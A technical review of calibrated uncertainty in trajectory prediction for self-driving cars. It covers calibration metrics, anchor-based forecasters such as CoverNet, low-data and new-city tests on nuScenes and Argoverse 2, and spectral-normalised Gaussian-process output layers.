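# Calibrated uncertainty in trajectory prediction for self-driving cars when data are scarce, the city is new, or the road is an intersection

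## What a forecaster predicts and what it means for its uncertainty to be calibrated

A self-driving car commits to a path several seconds ahead, and whether that path is safe depends on where the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be by then. A trajectory forecaster is a model that takes a map and the recent motion of these road users and outputs their possible future paths with probabilities. It sits between perception, which detects and tracks objects from camera, lidar and radar data, and planning, which chooses the car's own trajectory. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces how the field moved from physics-based models to neural networks that learn from recorded traffic. Because such a network depends on its recordings, its probabilities should be trusted least when the recordings are few or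 come from another city. Intersections are also reputed to be harder to forecast, because a driver there might do any of several things.

### From one second of motion to several paths

The forecaster in *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (Schlauch, Wirth and Klein, 2024) takes as input a vehicle's current state and an overhead image centred on that vehicle, showing the road layout and the last second of traffic. Its output covers the vehicle's next six seconds, with each path given as 12 points, two per second.

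CoverNet, a forecaster from 2020, treats the problem as classification. It uses a fixed set of candidate future paths, called anchor trajectories, taken from real driving. An algorithm picks enough anchors that every path in a sample of the recorded paths lies within 4 metres of one. This took 415 anchors on one data set and 518 on another. The network assigns each anchor a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. During training, the anchor nearest to the path the vehicle took counts as the correct class. Training can't remove all of the error, because the true path almost never coincides with an anchor. Many newer forecasters instead compute a handful of new paths for each scene. In the benchmark run by the robotaxi company Waymo, for example, forecasters predict six paths over eight seconds, each with a confidence.

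A planner that received only the predicted paths, without their probabilities, could guard against every path equally, but then the car would hardly ever enter a busy junction. If it trusted the top path alone, the car would sometimes pull out in front of a turning vehicle. Probabilities allow something in between. The planner in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) accepts a trajectory only if the chance of violating its safety constraint stays below 0.05. Contingency planners, which *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews, prepare a separate continuation for each predicted behaviour and choose among them as the other driver's intention becomes clear. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) notes that planners often have to discard some predicted paths to run in real time, and a low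 probability is the natural reason to discard one.

All of this assumes that the predicted probabilities are right. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.04 that an oncoming car will turn across the lane, but in situations of that kind the car turns 15 times in 100. If the turn would cause a collision, a planner with a risk limit of 0.05 will proceed at three times that limit. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) tested both kinds of error with the planner in the loop and found that overconfident predictions led to safety violations, while underconfident ones made the vehicle freeze. In pedestrian scenes, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that planning succeeded more often when the predictor's confidence levels were more accurate, though routes and travel times were somewhat longer.

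The same system can overestimate some risks and underestimate others. *CoSel* (2026), which studies cars that pool their detections with roadside sensors, compares predicted collision risk with the frequency of contact on simulated routes. Where the predicted risk was 0.35, contact followed in 24 per cent of cases, so a planner set to accept a risk of up to 0.3 was in fact accepting only about 0.2. But when the car used only its own sensors, 7.1 per cent of the trajectories with a predicted risk of zero hit another road user.

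### What more data would settle and what it would not

A probability of one half can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the model has seen. *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-junction where a vehicle is equally likely to turn left or right. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more relevant data would reduce it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a construction site with a layout that never occurred in training. They also divide aleatoric uncertainty into uncertainty about the destination and uncertainty about how a person will execute a manoeuvre once the destination is fixed.

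Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on the model's inputs. An overhead image of lanes and past positions, for example, does not show a car's indicator. Wang and colleagues count such missing inputs as a source of epistemic uncertainty, since a better input would remove it. But if the inputs are fixed, more images of the same kind would not reduce the uncertainty, so it is aleatoric by the definition above. The second reading is more useful for experiments that vary the amount of training data but not the inputs.

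The distinction matters because the remedies differ. When a driver could do either of two things, the planner should leave room for both, and collecting more recordings of that junction will not help much. When the scene is unfamiliar to the model, its probabilities are suspect, and Distelzweig and colleagues suggest precautions such as signalling a human to take over.

To measure the two parts, they use several models, or several plausible settings of one model's weights, and compare the resulting distributions. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. For M equally weighted models with distributions p₁ to p_M over the future,

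$$\underbrace{H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged forecast. The first term on the right is the mean entropy of the individual models. What is left over, I, is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model, and it grows as the models' forecasts move apart. Take two models that choose between "turn" and "straight":

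| Model 1 (turn, straight) | Model 2 (turn, straight) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

In the top two rows the averaged forecast is 0.5 for each outcome, so a planner that received only the average could not tell the rows apart, but the decomposition distinguishes them. In the top row each model assigns a fairly high probability to a different outcome, which points to missing knowledge. In the middle row both models assign 0.5 to each outcome.

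The bottom row shows how the method can fail. If drivers at that spot turn half the time, both models are badly wrong, but the epistemic term is still zero. It measures disagreement between the models, and models trained on the same recordings may make the same mistakes. The aleatoric term is computed from the models' probabilities, so it is accurate only if they are.

### Calibration, and what each score measures

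A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the outcomes to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70 per cent should occur. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes in each bin b the gap between mean confidence and observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting by the number of predictions in the bin:

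$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{freq}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a forecaster makes 100 predictions, and we consider only the top anchor in each. In 60 of them, the top anchor has a probability of 0.2 and is correct 15 times, a frequency of 0.25. In the other 40, it has a probability of 0.6 and is correct 18 times, a frequency of 0.45. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. The forecaster is underconfident in the low-probability bin and overconfident in the high-probability bin, but these errors don't cancel because the ECE uses the absolute value of each gap.

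Whether an ECE is small depends on the size of the probabilities. With hundreds of anchors, even the most likely one rarely gets much probability. CoverNet's top anchor is correct in 13.9 per cent of cases in Schlauch and colleagues' tests, and *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.05 for CoverNet. If that figure refers to the top anchor, as is the common convention, the average gap between predicted probability and hit rate is about a third of the hit rate.

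A low ECE also doesn't mean that forecasts are useful. A forecaster could ignore the scene, give each of the 415 anchors a probability of 1/415, and pick its top anchor at random. The pick would be correct once in 415 times on average, which matches the stated probability, so the ECE would be zero even though the forecast is worthless. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) compares ways of correcting lane-change probabilities and makes the related practical point that a correction is no use if it lowers the calibration error but greatly reduces accuracy.

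The uniform guesser scores poorly on negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, averaged over cases. Lower is better. Uniform guessing over 415 anchors scores ln 415 = 6.03, whatever the vehicles do. Schlauch and colleagues report that CoverNet with 415 anchors scores 3.47 when trained on all the data and 5.23 when trained on one per cent of it. These scores correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities for the correct anchor of about 1/32 and 1/187, and the second is not far above the 1/415 given by guessing.

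NLL is also a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the stated distribution is the true one. *AeroCast* (2026), a forecaster for flying obstacles, credits the general result to Gneiting and Raftery. If drivers turn 70 per cent of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an average NLL of 0.611 nats, compared with 0.693 for an underconfident forecast of 0.5 and 0.765 for an overconfident forecast of 0.9. Even the correct forecast averages 0.611 because the drivers are not fully predictable. A high NLL at some location therefore does not show by itself that the model could predict better there.

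NLL values also aren't comparable across different kinds of forecaster. Over 518 anchors, the uniform guess scores 6.25 instead of 6.03. Forecasters that output continuous distributions use a probability density. For a single Gaussian, *DD-MDN* (2026) gives the NLL, apart from a constant, as half the squared error, scaled by the predicted spread, plus half the logarithm of the determinant of the predicted covariance. This penalizes both misses and a wide spread. Since a density can exceed one, such an NLL can be negative and can't be meaningfully compared with 6.03.

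Rank (RNK) is the position of the correct anchor when the anchors are sorted from most to least probable according to the model. A perfect score is 1, and random ordering of 415 anchors gives 208 on average. CoverNet's RNK is 15.6 with all the data and 83.2 with one per cent of it. Manas and colleagues also describe RNK as a measure of calibration, which seems too generous because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. For example, if three anchors have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, squaring these and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The new forecast is much more confident, but every rank is the same.

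The most common scores in the field are distances. With ŷ for a predicted path, y for the true one, and T time steps,

$$\text{minADE}_k=\min_{j\le k}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y^{\,j}_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{minFDE}_k=\min_{j\le k}\lVert \hat y^{\,j}_T-y_T\rVert$$

where j runs over the k most probable predicted paths. In words, minADE is the average distance in metres between the true path and the best of those k paths, and minFDE is the distance at the final point. For k = 1 only the top path counts. For k = 5 the probabilities decide which five paths enter the comparison and have no influence after that. Schlauch and colleagues say that minADE₅ depends indirectly on calibration for this reason, but the squaring trick applies again: the forecast becomes bolder, the same five paths stay in, and the distance does not move.

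A forecaster can have a lower displacement error than another and still be worse calibrated. Manas and colleagues compare CoverNet with GVCL-Det, a version of it that first learns which anchors stay on the road. GVCL-Det has the better minADE₁ (4.55 metres against 4.92), but its ECE is more than three times as high (0.18 against 0.05) and its NLL is also worse (3.60 against 3.47). *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026), which uses Waymo's data, partly explains why. Without further processing of the outputs, the training objective that gives the best minFDE is "winner takes all", which directly optimises the distance of the best path, and models built for that goal differ in design from models built to fit the whole distribution. Distance is an even weaker guide to calibration when there are more paths to choose from. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based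 Trajectory Prediction* (2026) warns that a best-of-20 distance can fall without any improvement in the probabilities.

Well-calibrated path probabilities do not guarantee well-calibrated estimates of collision risk, which a planner needs. In *CoSel*, the ECE of the path probabilities was between 0.008 and 0.013, while the corresponding error for collision risk was between 0.073 and 0.079. Collision risk also depends on exactly where each path runs and on whether the other vehicle was detected.

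The field does not routinely check calibration. Wang and colleagues write that calibration "has received far less attention" than the quantification of uncertainty, and that most work produces diverse paths with likelihoods but rarely tests the likelihoods against outcomes. They attribute this partly to benchmarks that do not reward such testing. Their own overview of metrics includes likelihood and several confidence-weighted distances but not calibration error. They mention a few papers that use conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to build regions that contain the truth at a chosen rate. These papers add a guarantee afterwards but leave the forecaster's own probabilities unchanged. *AeroCast* made a similar criticism in 2026, writing that most forecasters with several output paths have their probabilities judged only indirectly, through best-of-k error or diversity.

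Waymo's challenge is a partial exception because it ranks entries by mean average precision, which penalises confident misses. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) uses this score as its main check on confidence. But the score depends on the order of the confidences across all predictions, so inflating every confidence while keeping that order would barely change it.

### Two data sets and two kinds of scarcity

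The experiments on small training sets and new cities mostly use two public datasets, both recorded by instrumented cars in urban traffic. nuScenes has about 5.5 hours of driving from Boston and Singapore, in 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. Argoverse 2 has 763 hours from six US cities, in 250,000 scenes of 11 seconds each. The standard tasks give the forecaster two seconds of past motion on nuScenes and five on Argoverse 2. Schlauch and colleagues shorten both to one second and predict only vehicles on Argoverse 2. Manas and colleagues also use one second on nuScenes. They argue that recent motion carries most of the predictive information and that a short history limits the effect of tracking errors.

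| Data set and city | Training samples | Share of training set | Validation samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **nuScenes** | 32,186 | 100% | 9,041 |
| Boston | 19,629 | 61% | 5,138 |
| Singapore | 12,557 | 39% | 3,903 |
| **Argoverse 2** | 161,379 | 100% | 23,113 |
| Miami | 42,214 | 26% | 5,984 |
| Austin | 34,681 | 21% | 4,985 |
| Pittsburgh | 33,391 | 21% | 4,803 |
| Dearborn | 20,579 | 13% | 3,001 |
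| Washington, D.C. | 20,546 | 13% | 2,976 |
| Palo Alto | 9,968 | 6% | 1,364 |

The counts are those of Schlauch and colleagues. (They print Singapore's share of the training data as 49 per cent, which their own counts show to be a slip for 39.)

A low-data regime is a test in which the model trains on a small part of the available recordings. Schlauch and colleagues reduce the training data in steps from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, which leaves about 320 samples on nuScenes. They draw each subset at random once, use it for every model, and average over five training runs. Sharing the subsets makes the comparison between models fair, but the reported standard deviations do not include variation from the choice of samples.

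Training on 10 per cent of the nuScenes samples is probably easier than training on data from a tenth as much driving. More than 32,000 training samples come from at most 1,000 scenes, an average of over 30 per scene. If the subset was drawn at random from all the samples, as it appears to have been, it still contains about three from each scene, so the training data include fewer examples but cover nearly as many streets.

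Location transfer means training in one city and testing in another. The change is large on nuScenes, where Manas and colleagues contrast Boston's grid-like roads and right-hand traffic with Singapore's curved intersections and left-hand traffic. On Argoverse 2, Schlauch and colleagues train in Palo Alto or in Miami and test in the other five cities. The table shows that Miami has more than four times as many training samples as Palo Alto, so training in Palo Alto combines a shortage of data with a change of city.

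Direct evidence on calibration is limited for both kinds of test. Schlauch and colleagues do not report ECE. In their main results, Manas and colleagues report ECE only for training on the full nuScenes set. They report NLL and RNK for reduced data and location transfer. NLL penalises miscalibration, but it also penalises every other fault in a forecast, so it does not measure calibration separately.

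## A Gaussian-process output layer that knows when an input is unfamiliar

A forecasting model trained on few recordings will be used in scenes unlike any of them, and its forecasts should be less confident there. Neural networks don't reliably behave this way. In Gaussian-process regression, an older statistical method, the variance of the predictions grows with distance from the training data. A spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) is a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer.

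### Gaussian processes and their early use on trajectories

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs correlate. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between the inputs:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

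It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero over a few multiples of the length scale ℓ. Suppose there are N training inputs with outputs y, and each output contains noise of variance σ². If the prior mean is zero, the prediction at a new input x* has mean and variance

$$\mu(x^*)=k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x^*)=k(x^*,x^*)-k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

Here K is the N × N matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k* is the vector of kernel values between x* and each training input.

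With a single training point, a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the variance at distance d reduces to 1 − exp(−d²)/1.1. If the training output is 1, the predictions are:

| Distance from the training point | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The training point has almost no influence on a prediction three length scales away, so the prediction reverts to the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1.

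The formula for the variance, unlike the one for the mean, does not include the outputs y. Ten observations at the same input would reduce the variance there from 0.09 to 0.01, whether or not their outputs agreed. The variance therefore measures epistemic uncertainty, which depends on how much training data lies near an input, and does not measure how much drivers differ from one another.

In early work on trajectories, Kim and colleagues modelled the paths of cars through crossings with Gaussian processes that map time to position, after rescaling every path to run from time 0 to time 1. As Tiger and Heintz explain in *Online Sparse Gaussian Process Regression for Trajectory Modeling* (2015), the confidence band of such a model is narrower where there are more samples, so a route with many recordings looks more tightly defined than a route with few. Kim and colleagues worked around this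 by drawing the same number of samples, three per time segment, for every route.

Tiger and Heintz fit a separate Gaussian process to each recorded path and then combine the J results at each moment:

$$\mu=\frac1J\sum_j\mu_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1J\sum_j\left(\sigma_j^2+\mu_j^2\right)-\mu^2$$

Suppose at some moment one car's position across the lane is 0 metres with a variance of 0.1, and another's is 1 metre with a variance of 0.3. The combined mean is 0.5 and the combined variance is 0.45. The average uncertainty about each car's own position contributes 0.2, and the difference between the two cars' mean positions contributes 0.25. More data on either path would not reduce the 0.25. An SNGP uses the ordinary posterior variance, not this combined one, and represents the differences among drivers through the probabilities it assigns to the anchors.

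The ordinary formulas are hard to apply to modern driving data sets for two reasons. First, inverting K + σ²I takes computation proportional to N³, where N is the number of training samples. With the 32,186 training samples of nuScenes, K has about a billion entries. With the 161,379 of Argoverse 2, it has 26 billion, and the inversion takes about 126 times as much computation as on nuScenes. Second, an overhead image has many thousands of pixel values, and Gaussian processes with standard kernels generalise poorly from inputs of that size, so a neural network has to condense the image first.

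### CoverNet and the error its anchors leave

For this, the driving experiments use CoverNet, the work of Phan-Minh and colleagues. In the version that Schlauch and colleagues use, the overhead image passes through ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network designed for image recognition. CoverNet joins the resulting features to the vehicle's current state and passes both through a further layer. The output layer then computes a score, or logit, for each anchor. On nuScenes there are 415 of these, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

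$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the NLL of the correct anchor.

A greedy algorithm picks the anchors. At each step it adds the recorded path that lies within 4 metres of the largest number of sampled paths not yet covered, and it stops when all are covered. A tighter bound would produce more anchors, which would follow real paths more closely but make classification harder.

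The 4-metre bound limits the approximation error, the gap between the true path and its nearest anchor, only for the sampled paths. Manas and colleagues note that a true path may be arbitrarily far from every anchor, which could happen with a manoeuvre missing from the sample. This is one reason why Schlauch and colleagues report NLL and RNK as well as distances, since both scores treat the nearest anchor as the true path and so exclude the approximation error. A better output layer doesn't reduce this error. An SNGP also divides its probability among the 415 anchors, so even its least confident forecast assigns no probability to a path that resembles none of them.

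### Why an ordinary output layer is overconfident far from its data

In an ordinary classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the features h that the preceding layers compute. With two classes and a single feature, for example, the logit for the first class might be 3h. At h = 1, where the training examples of that class lie, its predicted probability is 0.95. At h = 5, far from every training example, it is 0.9999997. Confidence grows with distance from the boundary between the classes, at h = 0, so it keeps rising as the input moves away from the data.

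Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, introduced SNGP to correct this. They begin by asking what a classifier should predict for an input outside the domain of its training data. Nothing in the data constrains the answer there, so they look for the forecast with the lowest loss in the worst case. For log loss and a broad family of other proper scores, the solution is

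$$p(y\mid x)=p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{x in domain})+p_{\text{uniform}}(y)\,P(\text{x out of domain})$$

The classifier should use what it has learned when an input is familiar and give every class equal probability when it is not. To come close to this, it needs some way to measure how far an input is from the training data, an ability the paper calls distance awareness.

The uniform forecast is too cautious for traffic because it is optimal only against an adversary who picks the outcome to which the model assigns the lowest probability. In a longer account of SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a non-uniform forecast can be sensible when the unfamiliar cases resemble familiar ones. Cars obey the same physics in every city, so a fast-moving car won't be standing still half a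 second later, even at a kind of junction that was absent from the training data.

### Spectral normalisation keeps different inputs apart

Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process makes the variance depend on the distance between feature vectors. This doesn't help if the earlier layers map an unfamiliar scene to the same features as a familiar one. Such feature collapse can easily happen, because training favors only distinctions that help classify the training examples. If the difference between a roundabout and an ordinary bend never affected the correct anchor in training, the network may discard that difference, and the Gaussian process can't recover it from the features.

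SNGP counters feature collapse by limiting how far each layer can distort distances. The method suits residual networks such as ResNet-50, in which a block adds a correction g(x) to its input, so that its output is x + g(x). Suppose the correction changes by at most α times the change in the input, with α below 1. The triangle inequality then limits how much the block can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs. Over a stack of B such blocks, which together compute h, the limits multiply:

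$$(1-\alpha)^{B}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;(1+\alpha)^{B}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower bound prevents different inputs from receiving identical features, and the upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input, such as pixel noise, from changing the features greatly.

To control α, training limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. After every training step, an inexpensive method called power iteration estimates this norm, λ. If λ exceeds a chosen limit c, the algorithm rescales the matrix:

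$$W\leftarrow \frac{c}{\lambda}\,W\quad\text{if }\lambda>c$$

Standard activation functions do not increase distances, so a correction with a single weight matrix then has an α of at most c.

The guarantee is weak in a deep network. In ResNet-50, which has 16 residual blocks, two inputs one unit apart could have features anywhere from 0.000015 to 657 units apart, even with α = 0.5. This rules out different inputs having identical features, but doesn't ensure that the more unfamiliar of two scenes ends up farther from the training data. The result also holds strictly only if the features have as many dimensions as the input, and image networks reduce the number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues accept this and call strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable", since a very tight limit pushes each block towards copying its input and leaves the network little capacity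 to learn.

In practice they use a still looser limit, setting c to 6 for a convolutional image network because lower limits reduced accuracy. With α = 6, 1 − α is negative, so the lower bound holds trivially. They explain that the true α is uncertain, because the procedure doesn't control the norm of a convolution precisely and other components, such as batch normalisation, rescale it further. Spectral normalisation in such a network is better seen as regularisation with a plausible rationale, and whether it preserves useful distances has to be tested empirically. Schlauch and colleagues choose the limit that gives the best NLL on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, which doesn't directly reward preserving distance.

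### Turning the Gaussian process into a trainable layer

The cubic cost remains, and in a neural network it would recur, because the features change with every training step and so does K. SNGP avoids K by means of random Fourier features. It passes the feature vector h through a fixed layer of m cosines:

$$\Phi(h)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\,\cos(Wh+b),\qquad \Phi(h)^\top\Phi(h')\approx \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\lVert h-h'\rVert^2\right)$$

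The entries of W are drawn at random from a standard Gaussian and the entries of b from the interval between 0 and 2π, and both stay fixed during training. The inner product of two Φ vectors approximates the RBF kernel, so a linear model on Φ approximates a Gaussian process on h. This reduces the computation from order N³ to order Nm². With the m = 1,024 features that Schlauch and colleagues use, the reduction is roughly a thousandfold on nuScenes and 25,000-fold on Argoverse 2.

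The approximation is least accurate far from the data, where the exact kernel is practically zero but the approximation with 1,024 features is typically off by about 0.03 in either direction. In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, the approximate process behaved like the exact one except for some periodic ripples. An exact Gaussian process has no fixed number of parameters, so its variance is always high for sufficiently distant inputs. But the approximate process has only m weights per class, and its variance becomes small everywhere if the training data are numerous and varied enough to determine them all. A related method called DUE avoids this by summarising the data through a set of representative inputs, though Schlauch and colleagues note that it is sensitive to how those inputs are initialised.

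The logit of anchor k is now β_k·Φ(h), where β_k is a vector of m trainable weights with a standard Gaussian prior. Ordinary gradient descent finds the most probable weights, and the prior acts as a penalty on large ones. To obtain a variance as well, SNGP needs the whole posterior distribution of the weights, which has no closed form for classification. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights, and takes the inverse covariance from the curvature of the log posterior at that point:

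$$\Sigma_k^{-1}=I+\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top,\qquad v_k(x)=\Phi(x)^\top\Sigma_k\,\Phi(x)$$

Here p_ik is the probability that the trained model assigns to anchor k in training scene i. Computing the sum takes one pass through the data at the end of training. Each scene reduces the variance in the direction of its feature vector, so the variance stays high for inputs whose feature vectors point in other directions.

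Because of the factor p(1 − p), a scene reduces an anchor's variance much more when the anchor's probability is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1. Suppose 100 scenes share one feature vector of length 1. If the model assigns the anchor a probability of 0.5 in each scene, the variance in that direction falls from 1 to 0.04. If the probability is 0.01, the variance falls only to 0.50. CoverNet spreads its probability over hundreds of anchors, so most of them could keep a high variance even after many similar scenes.

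The Laplace step discards any skew in the posterior and ignores other weight settings that fit the data about as well. The whole calculation also treats the features as given, which is probably a more serious problem. A small training set leaves ResNet-50's more than 20 million weights poorly determined, but SNGP includes no uncertainty about any of them. Liu and colleagues recommend an ensemble of SNGPs where computing resources permit, because separately trained networks learn different features.

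They also simplify the covariance for tasks with 100 or more classes. A separate matrix for each class would require a lot of computation, so they use a single matrix based on the highest class probability for each training example. The variance then still indicates that an input is unfamiliar, but it no longer shows which classes are in doubt.

The last step turns the mean and variance of the logits into probabilities. One option is to draw random logits from their Gaussian distribution and average the resulting softmax outputs. This is cheap, as it repeats only the last layer. The other is a mean-field formula, which Liu and colleagues found to perform about equally well:

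$$p(y\mid x)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(x)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right)$$

A high variance shrinks all the logits towards zero, which makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose one anchor has a logit of 5 and the other 414 have logits of 0. The leading anchor's probability is 0.26 with no variance, 0.14 with a variance of 1, and 0.02 with a variance of 10. Far from the training data, the logits themselves also return towards zero, as the mean did in the one-point example, so the forecast approaches a uniform distribution.

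The overall scale of the variance therefore matters a great deal, and the kernel alone does not determine it. Liu and colleagues set the scale by minimising NLL on a small held-out set. They compare this step to temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by one constant after training. In SNGP the divisor varies with the input, but its scale is fitted to familiar data.

The output is a single list of probabilities that mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. HetSNGP, covered in a later section, adds a second, input-dependent noise term to separate them.

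### What the layer changes in practice

Liu and colleagues tested the two components separately on CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured ECE on the ordinary test images and on corrupted copies, which simulate a change of conditions, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

| Model | ECE, clean images | ECE, corrupted images | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
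| Ordinary network | 0.023 | 0.153 | 3.9 |
| With spectral normalisation only | 0.025 | 0.178 | 5.2 |
| With Gaussian-process layer only | 0.029 | 0.175 | 5.6 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.018 | 0.090 | 6.3 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 0.010 | 0.087 | 38.1 |

Either change alone made calibration slightly worse, but the two together cut calibration error on corrupted images by about 40 per cent. This supports the argument that a distance-aware output layer needs features that preserve distance. The ensemble was somewhat better calibrated than SNGP on clean images and about equal on corrupted ones, but it took six times as long. That is a serious drawback in a car that must predict the motion of many road users several times a second.

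For driving, Schlauch and colleagues compared CoverNet with an SNGP version of it. This is the SNGP without prior, so called because it starts from an uninformative Gaussian over the weights, with no knowledge of roads or rules. With all the training data, the averages over five runs were:

| Data set and model | NLL | RNK | Top anchor correct | minADE₁ (m) | minADE₅ (m) | minFDE₁ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
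| **nuScenes** | | | | | | |
| CoverNet | 3.47 | 15.6 | 13.9% | 4.92 | 2.34 | 10.94 |
| SNGP without prior | 3.23 | 13.3 | 17.0% | 4.53 | 2.25 | 10.31 |
| **Argoverse 2** | | | | | | |
| CoverNet | 2.73 | 7.9 | 24.5% | 3.57 | 1.84 | 8.96 |
| SNGP without prior | 2.74 | 8.2 | 25.2% | 3.60 | 1.86 | 9.00 |

Every score improves on nuScenes. NLL drops by 0.24, so the typical probability of the correct anchor rises by about 27 per cent, from 1/32 to 1/25. The drop is much larger than the variation between training runs, which has a standard deviation of 0.06 for CoverNet and 0.01 for the SNGP.

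On Argoverse 2, the layer makes almost no difference. The top anchor is correct slightly more often, the other scores are marginally worse, and nearly all the gaps are within the variation between runs. The most likely reason is that Argoverse 2 provides five times as many training samples. Consistent with this, the SNGP gains an advantage there when the training set is much smaller, as the next section shows.

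The improvement on nuScenes appears to come at least partly from something other than better uncertainty. If all anchors share one variance, the mean-field formula divides every logit by the same number, which leaves the order of the anchors unchanged. RNK, minADE₁ and the share of correct top anchors depend only on that order, yet all three improved, so under a shared variance the gains must come from the logits themselves. Spectral normalisation and the cosine features may make the network less prone to overfitting, which would also explain why the benefit disappears when data are plentiful. The comparison changes both components at once, so it can't separate their effects. The test scenes also come from the same two cities as the training scenes, so these results provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

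### Does distance between images measure unfamiliarity?

The case for SNGP depends on scenes that are far from the training data in the network's feature space also being unfamiliar traffic situations. Spectral normalisation ties distances between features to distances between input images, which can be a poor guide to how much the traffic situations differ. Moving one car from the next lane into the target vehicle's path alters only a small patch of an overhead image, but it may change what every driver does next. Adding a large car park beside the road alters far more pixels and may not affect how anyone drives. Two-way streets in Boston and Singapore also have similar outlines, although traffic keeps to opposite sides.

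In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segù and colleagues (2022) tested the family of methods that SNGP belongs to, which estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single pass through one network. They found that many of these methods give poorly calibrated uncertainty when the data shift gradually from the training distribution, and do considerably worse than scalable Bayesian methods. They also found that stronger regularisation in distance-aware methods did not correlate strongly with better calibration or better detection of unfamiliar inputs. One would expect a stronger correlation if these methods worked because they preserve distance.

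The finding about the worst-calibrated methods applies less to SNGP than the finding about regularisation. Those methods derive uncertainty directly from an input's position among the hidden features, assuming that this position shows whether the prediction is correct. SNGP was the only method in the comparison to derive its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities, which training fits to the observed outcomes. The finding about regularisation is relevant because the limit c on the spectral norm sets the strength of regularisation in SNGP. It doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 results, which compared models with and without spectral normalisation. Some regularisation may help even if more doesn't help further, or it may help for reasons unrelated to distance.

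The 2022 SNGP paper, published after the first version of this critique, addresses the question of distance but does not cite Postels and colleagues. Liu and colleagues distinguish the surface distance between two inputs from their "semantic" distance, which is how much they differ in content. Noise can change an image's pixels a lot without changing what it shows, and adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. They prove that if a network keeps surface distances within bounds, it also keeps semantic distances within looser bounds. For example, if two scenes differ ten times as much in content as in pixels, the guaranteed minimum separation, relative to the difference in content, is ten times smaller.

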